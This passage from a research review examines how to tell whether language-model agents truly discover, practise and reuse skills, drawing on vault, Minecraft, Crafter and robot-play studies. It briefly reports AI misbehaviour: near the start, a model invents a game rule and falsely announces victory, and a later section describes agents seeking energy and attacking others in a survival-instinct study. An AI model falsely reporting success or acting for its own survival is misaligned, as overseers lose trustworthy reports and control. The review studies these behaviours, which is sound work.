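The doors, keys, shards and machine get new random names in every episode, and the kind of name affected the results. With pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand", Claude Opus solved 24 of 40 episodes, but it invented a fantasy game with a "masterglyph" and falsely announced victory. With random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", it lost track of what it was holding and solved none. Single letters worked best, with 26 solved and no invented rules, so the researchers used them for the main experiments. An assessor who renames objects should check for both problems, because an agent that can't keep track of the names may seem unable to discover anything.

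Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split success into parts:

| Term | Meaning in the vault | Meaning when the task is to get rotten flesh |
|---|---|---|
| Success, *S* | The agent opens all the doors | The agent gets rotten flesh |
| Curiosity, *C* | It holds both of the right shards | It sees a zombie |
| Recognition, *R* | It builds the machine, given that it holds the shards | It realises that zombies drop rotten flesh, given that it sees one |
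| Efficiency, *E* | It opens all the doors, given that it built the machine | It kills the zombie, given that it knows what zombies drop |
| Success without the tool, *G* | It opens all the doors by grinding | It gets rotten flesh in some other way |

Every term is a probability. An agent that wins with the machine must have held the shards, built the machine and then opened the doors, which has probability *C* × *R* × *E*. All other wins belong to *G*, so:

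**S = CRE + G**

Two agents can have the same success rate for different reasons. Suppose one has *C* = 0.9, *R* = 0.8, *E* = 0.9 and *G* = 0.1, and another has *C* = 0.95, *R* = 0.2, *E* = 0.95 and *G* = 0.57. Both win about 75% of the time, but the first usually wins by building the machine and the second by grinding.

In Voyager, *R* was practically 1, because GPT-4 already knew what zombies drop. If an agent with that knowledge sees a zombie in 90% of runs and kills it in 80% of those, it succeeds in 72% of runs without discovering anything. With unfamiliar names and drops, *R* might be 0.25, and the same agent would succeed this way in only 18% of runs. It might also kill a zombie in self-defence and then find the flesh on the ground. That success would count under *G*, even though it could be how the agent discovers what zombies drop. These figures are invented, because Klein-Seetharaman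 and colleagues propose measuring the terms in Voyager but have not done so.

### Why building was the better choice

The action budget makes grinding possible but risky. When an agent has *k* of the *n* keys, each examination has an (*n* − *k*)/*n* chance of yielding a new one, so finding a new key takes *n*/(*n* − *k*) examinations on average. Adding these up from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1 gives *n* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*). For ten doors this is 10 × 2.93 = 29.3 examinations. Using the keys takes another ten actions, for an expected total of 39.3. The researchers set the budget at 1.2 times this figure, rounded down, which is 47. After ten actions for the doors, the agent has 37 left for examining, which gives it an 80.9% chance of finding all ten keys.

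The machine is safer. With four kinds of shard, an agent needs an average of 8.3 examinations to see every kind and 3.5 attempts to find the right pair, then at most 20 actions to get and use the keys. The total is at most 31.8 actions on average. Even if the agent tries all six possible pairs, it has 21 actions left for finding the shards, which is enough 99.1% of the time.

Each model played 180 episodes, with nine to eleven doors and two to four kinds of shard. Larger models generally won more often, but they did not build the machine more often. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 built it less often than the 4-billion-parameter version. Curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size, but the larger models had the right shards and didn't combine them.

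Four of the ten models built the machine too rarely for a reliable estimate of their efficiency, so the researchers left them out of these comparisons. Among those excluded were the 2B version of Qwen3.5, the smallest model tested, and a 72B model from an older family. The decline with size therefore applies to models that could build the machine reasonably often, and very small models were also poor at building it.

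### Long division with unlabelled tools

A second experiment isolates the decision to try a tool. The agent receives a long division problem and between 4 and 20 tools with names such as "tool_k" and identical, uninformative descriptions. Recognition here is the chance that the agent calls the one tool that gives the answer before submitting its own. To estimate this, the researchers made every tool return "no result", then scored each run once for each tool, as if that tool had been the working one.

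| Qwen3.5 model | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition when the prompt only mentioned the tools | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Average tool calls under that prompt | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Recognition when the prompt added that one tool worked | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

Under the first prompt, the share of wins rose from 0.46 for the 2B model to 0.88 for the 27B model, while recognition fell almost to zero. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues attribute this to how many problems each model could solve by hand. The 2B model solved only 35 of 180 this way and tried the tools because it had few other options, while the 27B model solved 157 and mostly ignored the tools. The researchers consider ignoring the tools short-sighted, since solving by hand may become hopeless as problems get harder.

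The 27B model's choice was reasonable for these problems. It won most of the time, every tool call used up part of a limited budget, and nothing in the prompt suggested that any tool was worth trying. The name "recognition" is somewhat misleading, because the experiment mainly measures willingness to try. Once the prompt said that one tool could solve the problem, the 27B model made 5.6 calls on average, so its low score did not reflect an inability. The 32B model of the older Qwen3 family had a more serious problem under the first prompt. It solved none of its 180 problems by hand and still had a recognition of only 0.06. This rose to 0.85 with the added sentence.

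The same could happen with food in Minecraft. An agent with plenty of bread has little reason to put an unfamiliar item in an unfamiliar box, so if it never cooks, that doesn't mean it was unable to discover cooking.

The study was limited to two artificial environments and few episodes per configuration. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the newer Qwen models for the division problems, and no model in that experiment was larger than 32B. Their explanation, including the idea that medium-sized models are overconfident, is based on counts of tool calls and on transcripts. They suggest testing it more directly by having the model estimate its chance of solving a problem by hand before it chooses a method.

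### Goals can also come from training text

Training text can give an agent a reason to look for food as well as a method of getting it. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of simple agents competing for resources. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. The prompt gave the agents no goal, but they still sought energy. GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps. All the models tended to travel further than a random walk would.

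The researchers also placed pairs of agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3%. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, so the differences between models are uncertain.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to training text. People often write about getting resources, avoiding danger and staying alive, and a model that learns to predict such text picks up the same priorities. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because every agent ran on a model trained on such text, with no other kind of model for comparison.

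The prompt set no survival goal, but it told the agents that an energy source gives 50 units, that they die if their energy falls below zero, and that they can "attack and kill" others to get their energy. The agents therefore didn't discover foraging or attacking, though they did decide to stay alive without being asked to. Even that decision depended on the prompt's wording. When the researchers added "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. The researchers interpreted GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, but the drop would fit equally well with a model drawing on one kind of text for emergencies and another for games.

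Renaming would be a useful test for recall. If energy were called "k" and death "leaving the grid", and an agent still collected "k", its behaviour would be harder to explain as recall of survival stories. Masumori and Ikegami tried other phrases for "attack and kill" and saw similar behaviour, but every version still contained the word "attack".

### Agents with no language to recall

Agents without a language model cannot have read a guide. Their skills show what interaction alone can produce, and how long it takes.

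In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), a team mainly from OpenAI, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of boxes, ramps and walls. They used reinforcement learning, which changes a network's weights so that it chooses rewarded actions more often. The hiders received 1 point when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but got no reward for touching an object.

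After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers were using ramps to get in. The hiders then learned to move the ramps away and lock them, and the researchers expected the progression to end there. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters, using a quirk of the simulation that let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it. The hiders responded by locking every box. The designers had set hiding as the goal and supplied the grab and lock actions, but they had not instructed the agents to build shelters or ride boxes, and they had not expected the box-riding.

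Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, removed the reward as well. Their populations, some with more than 60,000 agents, live on a grid with water, energy and biomass, the material an agent needs to reproduce. A small neural network with random initial weights controls each agent. An agent that has gathered enough can copy itself, with small random changes to the weights. Project leader Aaron Walsman explains in John (2026), *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation".

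Foraging evolved in these populations. On a map with ocean on one side and land on the other, agents without a sense of direction wandered ashore, couldn't find their way back to water and died, leaving their biomass on land. Agents with a compass evolved a way to walk inland, collect the biomass and return. This happened in every run on maps of at least 256 by 256 cells. On ocean maps, agents that could see the surrounding cells moved less, ate more and attacked less often than blind ones, with a kill rate of about 75%. Blind agents sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently when they had gathered in dense clusters, so a high kill rate alone doesn't prove that the seeing agents had become skilled hunters.

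The designers supplied eating, attacking and reproducing as ready-made actions, and evolution determined when the agents used them. No individual agent learned to forage, because the networks had no memory and their weights stayed fixed for life. Foraging developed in the population over generations, as the weights that produced it survived.

These studies show that foraging can appear without training text or a reward for eating, but they don't make it more likely that a particular language model agent discovered it. If anything, the slow progress in hide-and-seek makes instant success in Minecraft look more like recall. The games by Li and colleagues show that an agent that reasons well can discover some rules within a few episodes, but it still has to make the relevant observations before it acts on the rule.

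### When recalled knowledge counts as learning

A defender of the Minecraft agents could reply that an agent that knows a recipe still has to find a cow in this particular terrain, write a program that works and keep the furnace supplied with fuel. Lee and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They compared two agents that used the same 7B model and had the complete, correct recipes. One obtained the requested item in 79% of attempts and the other in 34%. The difference came from how each harness turned the recipes into actions.

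Agents also struggle to apply knowledge they have discovered themselves. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) introduced Minecraft tasks that require an agent to discover something and then apply it. In April 2026, even the best models succeeded at only 26% of them. Applying knowledge was the hardest part for most models, while the strongest increasingly struggled to identify what they needed to find out. Li and colleagues give an example from a game about a haunted inn. Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but then assigned rooms one at a time until a later guest had no safe room. In the next episode, it reserved rooms for the guests with the fewest options.

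Carrying out a recipe takes skill, but it counts as learning only when retained experience improves the result. Suppose an agent recalls that furnaces cook beef and loads eight pieces, but its program stops after 60 seconds with two still raw. It writes down that eight pieces need a time limit of more than 80 seconds. In a new world, it cooks all eight at the first attempt, while copies without the note keep making the original mistake. The agent has learned to operate a furnace through its harness. It did not discover cooking, because it already knew that furnaces cook beef, so it would be misleading to report that it "learned to cook".

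## Getting an agent to explore without a task

An agent has to try a furnace to learn how to use one. If the designers ask for cooked beef, the agent has a reason to try it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes this as the standard setting for language model agents, in which they take every action to earn the reward for an assigned goal. If nobody assigned a goal, an assessor has to find out what else led the agent to practise.

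### What agents do by default

Many agents do very little without a task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models a folder of working records, such as the proposals in a city's budget round, and up to 50 turns. Three of the prompts contained no task. One was "Do what you want." In these runs, 96.9% of agents read the records, but only 18.7% produced a document or chose a task for themselves. About 80% were idle: they wrote no file and continued until the turns or the time ran out. When the prompt asked for a summary of the files, 86% produced something.

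Most of the ten models were small or already dated. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was tested only later, with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." It worked on one of the problems hidden in the records in 87% of runs, compared with 3.1% for nine of the original models. Hunger and nightfall in Minecraft also give an agent more reasons to act than a folder that never changes. An agent without a task may therefore act on its own, but an assessor can't assume that it will practise anything.

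### Signals that can replace a task

Researchers have tried several ways to give an agent direction without assigning a task. Systems often combine them.

| Signal | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-written goals | A model proposes a task and the agent practises it | "Cook one piece of beef" |
| Relabelling | The agent acts first, and a model then describes what it achieved | The agent kills a cow while looking for wood, and the harness saves the actions as "get raw beef" |
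| Novelty | The agent prefers places or activities it has rarely tried | It has smelted iron many times, so it puts something else in the furnace |
| Feedback from a second model | Another model reads the agent's record and points out weaknesses | "You keep starving, so practise finding food" |

Voyager's curriculum was an example of the first signal. Relabelling is useful because a failed attempt at one goal often shows how to achieve another.

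Earlier methods measured novelty by counting, for example, how often an agent had visited a place. Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* (2024) describes two systems that used a language model to judge novelty instead. In Intelligent Go-Explore, GPT-4 chose which saved game state to return to and decided whether a new state was interesting enough to save. The system won 22 of 25 games in which it had to collect coins in a maze, while four comparison methods won none. The second system, OMNI-EPIC, used language models to write new tasks as code and to judge whether they were interesting. It produced more than 200 tasks, including playing football with two goals and clearing dishes in a restaurant. Jakob Foerster, a computer scientist at Oxford, objected that relying on a fixed model trained on human data limits how inventive such systems can be.

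People also choose the signal. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) points out that the designers of current systems still fix in advance what counts as interesting, or the range of questions. *Is this machine playing?* makes a similar criticism of engineered signals, and its Eko agents explore without a separate stage for generating tasks. In a harness audit, the signal therefore counts as a supplied goal.

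### LMA3 in a text kitchen

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, an early agent that combined self-written goals with relabelling. (Autotelic means pursuing one's own goals.) LMA3 played CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven ingredients. Each episode lasted 25 actions, and the game listed the valid commands at every step. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, described and judged what happened, while a much simpler program chose the actions.

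1. In the first episode, the agent chose commands at random.
2. ChatGPT read the record and listed up to ten things the agent had achieved, with the step at which each happened.
3. In a separate call, ChatGPT checked each item against the record. If it agreed, the agent saved the commands up to that step under the description. If it already had commands for that goal, it kept the shorter sequence.
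4. For the next 4,000 episodes, the agent picked saved goals at random and replayed their commands, sometimes stopping early. It spent the remaining steps on random commands, favouring those it had rarely used.
5. After that, ChatGPT received the previous episode and up to 60 achieved goals, and combined two to four of these into a harder one. One such goal was to fry a potato, roast an apple and serve both on a dining chair.
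6. At the end of each episode, ChatGPT judged whether the agent had reached the goal and its parts, and labelled the new record as before.

Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. To see whether these included things people would care about, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 test goals, mostly about picking up, cutting and cooking. They compared LMA3 with an agent trained on exactly these goals, using code that recognised each one. LMA3 reached a final success rate of 0.98, and the comparison agent reached 1.00.

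LMA3 reached 0.98 with help from the comparison agent's recognition code, which the researchers used after training to search LMA3's saved commands for sequences that achieved the test goals. LMA3 had often achieved a goal while ChatGPT described something else. The score therefore measures whether the agent had ever achieved the test goals rather than whether it could find the right commands in its own memory when asked.

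A version without step 5 and with simpler examples in the labelling prompt also scored 0.98. Random commands and relabelling were enough for these goals. Most were easy, since the agent could cook an ingredient with a single command once it was holding it. The hardest was to complete the recipe in the kitchen's cookbook, which only two of the five LMA3 runs managed.

The kitchen was also identical at the start of every episode, so the agent could succeed by repeating a recorded sequence of actions. The researchers chose this set-up to save money and did not aim for skills that generalise. LMA3 therefore shows that an agent can collect useful goals unaided, but it does not show that the agent learned to cook.

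### Exploring before naming the task in Crafter

*Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes EXIF, a method that uses relabelling to change a model's weights. In tests in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, GPT-4o was the explorer and a smaller model was the trainee.

- Explore: GPT-4o played 50 episodes with no goal except to survive as long as possible.
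- Label: Code divided the records wherever the player's condition, belongings or surroundings changed, and kept the last four steps of each piece. GPT-4o then wrote a short instruction that the piece fulfilled.
- Train: The researchers adjusted the trainee's weights so that it responded to each instruction with the explorer's actions.
- Get feedback: The trainee played 20 episodes, and GPT-4o identified what it still did badly. After the first round, for example, it recommended practising stone tools.
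- Repeat: GPT-4o explored again with this advice in its prompt. There were three rounds in total.

The study used two measures, both based on the game's 22 achievements. The first was the number of skills learned. The researchers told the agent what to do, supplied any items it needed, and counted a skill as learned if the agent succeeded in at least half of ten trials. The second was average progress, the share of achievements an agent reached in one game when it started with nothing and received no specific task, averaged over 20 games.

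| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: skills | Qwen2.5-7B: progress | Llama 3.1 8B: skills | Llama 3.1 8B: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 11.6% ± 1.7 | 7 | 11.4% ± 1.2 |
| Tasks proposed before exploring | 10 | 24.5% ± 8.3 | 11 | 23.5% ± 3.3 |
| Exploration first, no feedback | 11 | 26.2% ± 2.6 | 12 | 27.0% ± 3.3 |
| Exploration first, with feedback | 15 | 30.4% ± 2.6 | 14 | 31.9% ± 3.1 |

GPT-4o itself had 15 skills and an average progress of 35.5%. The full method clearly improved both trainees. How much feedback contributed is less certain, because average progress was only four to five points higher than with exploration alone, and each average has a standard error of about three points.

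The best argument for exploring first is that it produces more valid training data. When GPT-4o explored first, 70% of the examples were valid, meaning that the task was possible and the actions matched it, compared with less than 30% when it proposed tasks in advance. One of the impossible proposals was "Smelt raw beef into cooked beef using coal in the furnace". Crafter has no raw beef, so GPT-4o was probably recalling Minecraft, where this works. Relabelling avoids this error because the label describes something the agent has already done.

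Since the trainee imitated GPT-4o, it may have absorbed GPT-4o's existing knowledge. Two results suggest that this does not fully explain its improvement. Qwen2.5-7B also improved substantially when it served as its own explorer, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop, the trained Qwen model earned a reward of 52.6, compared with 16.5 for GPT-4o.

However, the agent did receive some instruction about hunting. The exploration prompt contains the phrase "hunt cow to restore 'food' level" and an instruction to prioritise eating when the agent's levels are low. The test prompt contains the same phrase about cows. "No specific task" therefore means only that the researchers did not name a target achievement.

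### An agent that writes its own to-do list

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) studied an agent that worked on a computer rather than in a game. It ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and could list, read and write files. In each run, the harness prompted the agent to propose a task, solve it by writing code, and save a summary in a memory file for the next run.

The agent solved its tasks well but chose dull ones. Over several runs without human input, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker and several programs that test for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to training data, where such exercises are common. A person could steer the agent towards more novel tasks, but it didn't save the advice, so the effect soon disappeared. The study is purely qualitative. A larger model might choose better tasks.

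### Robots that practise before a task arrives

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, let simulated robot arms play for 50 rounds before assigning any task. In each round, a language model proposed several things to try, and a formula chose between them:

**score = novelty × learnability**

The novelty of combining an object with a skill is 1/√(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of times the agent has already combined them. It falls from 1 to 0.5 after three attempts. If a task involves several combinations, their novelty values are averaged. Learnability is 4*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. It is highest at *r* = 0.5 and zero when success is certain or impossible.

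In one logged round, the candidates included closing a drawer, putting a cloth into a drawer and lifting a tissue box. The harness gave all three a novelty of 1, so the choice depended on learnability. Closing the drawer was too easy (*r* = 0.90, score 0.36) and placing the cloth was too hard (*r* = 0.05, score 0.19). Lifting the tissue box had the highest score (*r* = 0.19, score 0.62). The robot failed four times to lift it, and a model then drafted a new function for centring the grip. When a task succeeded, the harness saved reusable parts of the program in a skill library.

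Zhang and colleagues then froze the library and tested the system on 60 held-out tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark. It succeeded in 43.8% of trials, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0, a simpler agent that had not played. But this comparison changes the harness as well as the experience. A further experiment, with fewer trials for the new harness, separates the two:

| Harness at test time | No play | Random tasks in play | Tasks chosen by the formula |
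|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| The new system | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

Within the same harness, play added 8 to 9 points, and the better harness alone added 13. Random practice hardly helped, so the choice of tasks mattered. Extra computation doesn't explain the gain from play. When CaP-Agent0 received more attempts at test time, to match the computation used in play, it reached only 26.0%.

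The library from play also raised CaP-Agent0's average success in RoboSuite, a simulator that the robot had never played in, from 40.3% to 49.1%. On a different benchmark, however, it lowered the agent's success at picking up objects from 23% to 14%.

### When the agent repeats easy goals

An agent that chooses its own goals can succeed often by repeating one it has already mastered. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared 175 people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a potion-making game. On each of 144 turns, players chose which of six potions to make, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. People gradually explored and learned recipes, and differed in which potions they chose. Most models either kept making one potion they had solved or performed poorly.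 Asking models to reason step by step helped only a little. The models tested are no longer the leading ones.

The game ended with a surprise test on all the potions. A player who made the same potion every time would have had a perfect record until the test, then failed it. An assessor should therefore look at the choice of goals as well as the success rate. Molinaro and colleagues measured how often a player chose the same goal twice in a row, the share of easy goals, and the entropy of the choices. Entropy is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of turns spent on each goal. With six goals, it is 1.79 if the player chooses them equally often and 0 if the player chooses only one. Rising success with falling entropy suggests that the agent has stopped exploring.

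Goals with the same meaning need to be grouped before they are counted. LMA3's 9,000 goals included different wordings for similar actions, such as "grab" and "pick up", so the count overstates their variety.

Poor records can also cause repetition. The agent in Nachkov and colleagues' study sometimes saved a result without the task that produced it, then proposed the same task in the next run. In a log, this appears as a repeated task that is missing from the memory file the agent had just read. The tasks were most varied when the agent saved the task, actions and outcome together.

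Agents can also repeat actions without any clear goal. Kozachek and Srivastava found that agents reopened files they had already read in 27.3% of all turns. The Minecraft equivalent would be an agent that keeps checking the same chest or walking the same path without doing anything new.

### When the agent wrongly believes it succeeded

If the agent's own model decides whether it reached a goal, failed attempts can enter the skill library as successes. Colas and colleagues compared ChatGPT's verdicts with human ones on 100 episodes. ChatGPT accepted 9% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. Wrongly accepted failures are a bigger problem when goals are hard, because the agent fails more often. If it succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the judge would accept about 9 of the successes and 8 of the 90 failures, so nearly half of the approved attempts would be failures.

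Judging from images whether an action failed is harder. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports how well thirteen vision-language models detected failed robot actions. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

A false success shows up in a log when, for example, the verdict is "cooked beef: success" but the steak count has not risen. Failure on reuse can also be a sign of a false success, though the skill may have worked only in the original situation. The play system by Zhang and colleagues tracks failures on reuse automatically. It had marked a function for planning a grip from above as verified, but withdrew the label after the function succeeded in only 6 of 26 uses.

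### When the goals come from the prompt

Goals that an agent writes for itself may still repeat what its designers wrote. LMA3's labelling prompt included examples such as roasting an onion and slicing a pepper, so the agent's cooking and cutting goals came partly from the designers. When the researchers replaced simple examples with more elaborate ones, such as cooking several vegetables in one episode, the agent collected more goals that combined several actions.

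The robot study prompted the model to play "a 3-4 year old child" who does one simple thing at a time. The logged tasks have the same tone, with openings such as "I wonder what happens if I lift". Of the ten tasks before the tissue box, six were about lifting an object straight up. These tasks are poor evidence of what the system would choose without the prompt, though the lifting may have been sensible practice for a robot arm.

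An agent may take its goals from examples in its prompts. Designers can check this by searching the prompts for examples that match the agent's goals, then changing those examples and rerunning the agent. Suppose an agent in a text kitchen often sets itself the goal of roasting onions. If the designers replace the roasting example with one about washing dishes, and the agent then washes dishes and stops cooking, the goal came from the prompt. If it keeps cooking, the goal may come from the model's training text or from something in the game, such as hunger. Removing hunger from the game would help show which.

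## Checking that a skill is stored and used again

Practice helps an agent later only if something carries over from it. An agent that cooked beef yesterday may have saved nothing, or it may have saved a program it never uses again. A large skill library is therefore weak evidence of learning. One theorem-proving system collected more than 20,000 results in its library, but only one of them appeared word for word in a second finished proof.

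### Where a skill can persist

An agent can keep a skill as saved code, as written instructions or notes, or in the weights of its model.

| | Saved code | Written instructions or notes | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent writes a program, and the harness saves it after a success | The agent or another model writes a text, sometimes with small scripts | Designers train the model on records of successful actions |
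| Finding | A search by description, or a call from another program | The harness loads the file, or the agent opens it when its title fits the task | No search, since the weights affect every output |
| Correcting | Edit the faulty line and run the program again | Rewrite the sentence and see whether the agent follows it | Train again, which may change other behaviour too |
| Losing | A bad edit, a failed search or a changed command in the harness | Overwriting, careless condensing or never opening the file | Training on something else, or a switch to another model |

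Saved code carries out the same steps every time, so it takes little compute to run and is easy to test. It breaks when the steps no longer suit the situation, for example when the agent has moved a furnace and the code still sends it to the old location.

Written instructions are more flexible, but the model has to find and interpret them. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard format, a folder with one main text file and optional scripts, reference documents and templates. When the agent starts, the harness loads only the details at the top of the main file, such as the skill's name and a short description. It loads the full instructions once the agent chooses the skill, and the other files on demand. The agent may therefore never read good instructions if their description is vague. Notes can also be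 wrong, as some in the Eko agents' memory files were.

A model doesn't have to search for a skill stored in its weights, but the skill is harder to inspect than a file, and later training can damage it (catastrophic forgetting). Files also have the advantage that other models can use them, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillsBench*.

### What counts as one reuse

An assessor can count a reuse when four conditions hold:

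1. The agent or the harness retrieves the stored item during a task.
2. The agent runs the program or follows the instructions.
3. The task differs from the one that produced the item.
4. The result is better or cheaper than when the same agent starts afresh.

The log usually settles retrieval and shows whether a program ran. The fourth condition needs comparison runs, as in the working test of learning.

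It is harder to tell whether an agent followed a text or adapted an old program. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) measures such "soft use" by the share of a stored item's words that would have to be deleted or replaced for the item to appear in the new solution. Extra words between the matching ones don't count. If 36 of a saved program's 40 words and symbols appear in the same order in a new program, the share is 4 out of 40, or 10%.

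A model tends to write similar code for similar tasks, even when it has not seen the old program, so the researchers compared retrieved items with items that the same system had written but not retrieved. An item had to appear in two solutions to count as reused once, because its first appearance is ordinary use.

### When a saved "cook meat" program pays

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent uses 20,000 extra tokens to turn its first successful attempt at cooking into a general program, test it and describe it. Writing new code for a later meal would take 6,000 tokens. Finding and running the saved program takes 1,500, but this fails 20% of the time, and the agent then has to write new code.

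An average use costs 1,500 + 0.2 × 6,000 = 2,700 tokens, which saves 3,300. The program has paid for itself after 20,000 / 3,300 = 6.1 uses, so on the seventh. With *W* for the cost of writing, *F* for a fresh start, *c* for a use and *p* for the failure rate:

**uses needed = W / (F(1 − p) − c)**

At a failure rate of 50%, the agent needs 14 uses to break even. At 75%, the program saves no tokens, so it never breaks even. The formula assumes that the agent notices each failure. If the program stops early and the agent eats raw beef, the token count doesn't include that loss.

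Searching the library also uses tokens. Suppose that for every meal, the harness also searches before nine other tasks, using 300 tokens each time, and finds nothing useful. Those searches reduce the saving by 2,700 tokens, so the program now needs 34 uses.

### Programmatic Skill Networks

*Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes an agent for Minecraft and Crafter whose saved programs call one another. Each program has a record of what it needs and what it produces. Given a goal, the planner searches for a program that produces it, then for programs that supply whatever that one needs. It calls the language model for a new plan only when no saved program fits.

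When a run fails, the model goes through the record of calls to find the faulty program and edits it. The harness makes such edits rarer for reliable programs. It gives each program a value *V*, which is its success rate minus a penalty for having few runs behind it, and then sets:

**chance of an edit = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(5(V − 0.6)))**

A program with a value of 0 has a 96% chance of being edited, and one with a value close to 1 has a 21% chance. After a success, the harness also looks for duplicate programs and shared parts, and merges them. It reverses a merge if the success rate on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

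Shi and colleagues compared the agent with Voyager on the same models. The hardest milestone that either agent reached regularly was a diamond tool:

| Agent | Model | Runs with a diamond tool | Average iterations in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | GPT-5-mini | 6 of 6 | 35 |
| Full system without repair | GPT-5-mini | 0 of 3 | none succeeded |
| Voyager | GPT-5-mini | 2 of 6 | 99 |
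| Full system | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6 of 6 | 49 |
| Voyager | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1 of 6 | 94 |

With GPT-5-mini, the full system took 5 iterations to make wooden tools and Voyager took 6. The version without repair also kept up as far as iron tools. Saving programs was enough for short tasks, but long tasks also depended on correcting those programs.

The researchers found two direct signs of reuse. The full system's library levelled off and later shrank a little, while the library kept growing in a control version that always wrote a new program. The share of programs called by more than one other program approached 0.4 in a single run with GPT-5-mini and averaged 0.15 over six runs with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Many programs called the ones for setting up a crafting table and for gathering a resource.

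These measures show that programs used one another, but not how much the agent gained from it. The comparison with the control version covers only the size of the library. The comparison with Voyager also involves a different planner and repair method, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of reuse. It also counts iterations, and an iteration that includes fault-finding and merging probably takes more computation than one of Voyager's.

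Shi and colleagues also tested retention by giving the agent its earlier tasks again each time it mastered a new one. Their agent kept succeeding at them, while Voyager's success rate fell sharply. Adding programs to a library doesn't necessarily erase the old ones, so an assessor who sees such a decline should check whether the search still finds the old programs.

Reorganising a skill library after play helped less than reorganising it during play. After Claude Opus 4.5 reorganised 58 of Voyager's saved programs, Voyager succeeded at 69% of a fixed series of tasks, while the agent that reorganised its programs as it played succeeded at 85%.

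### The Bottom-Up Agent

In *Rethinking Agent Design*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler kind of stored skill in the card game Slay the Spire and the strategy game Civilization V. Their Bottom-Up Agent ran on GPT-4o, saw only the screen and acted only with the mouse. The prompts did not include goals, rules or even the game's name, though GPT-4o may well have recognised both games.

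A skill here is a recorded sequence of mouse actions. The agent begins with single actions, adds another at random to a sequence that has worked, and keeps the result if the screen changes. GPT-4o describes each skill, picks candidates for the current situation and judges their effect. The harness removes skills that repeatedly do badly.

The agent cleared 13 floors in Slay the Spire. GPT-4o without the skill system cleared one floor, or eight when the prompt explained the game's aims and controls. In Civilization V, the agent lasted 50 turns and researched eight technologies. The best comparison agent, Claude 3.7 with explanations of this kind in its prompt, lasted 17 turns and researched three technologies.

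Most of that advantage may come from the harness. Without its method of searching ahead among candidate skills, the agent cleared one floor in a shorter test instead of six. A better indication of what the stored skills contributed is a series of four rounds in Slay the Spire, each of 100 steps, in which the agent kept its library from one round to the next:

| Round | Skills at the start | Added | Removed | Floors cleared | Game score |
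|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 59 | 16 | 5 | 7 | 41 |
| 3 | 70 | 26 | 0 | 8 | 53 |
| 4 | 96 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 48 |

The agent improved by two floors while its library grew from zero to 96 skills. The improvement is modest, and chance could explain part of it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the skills only replay fixed actions and do not transfer from one game to the other.

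### EvoSkill

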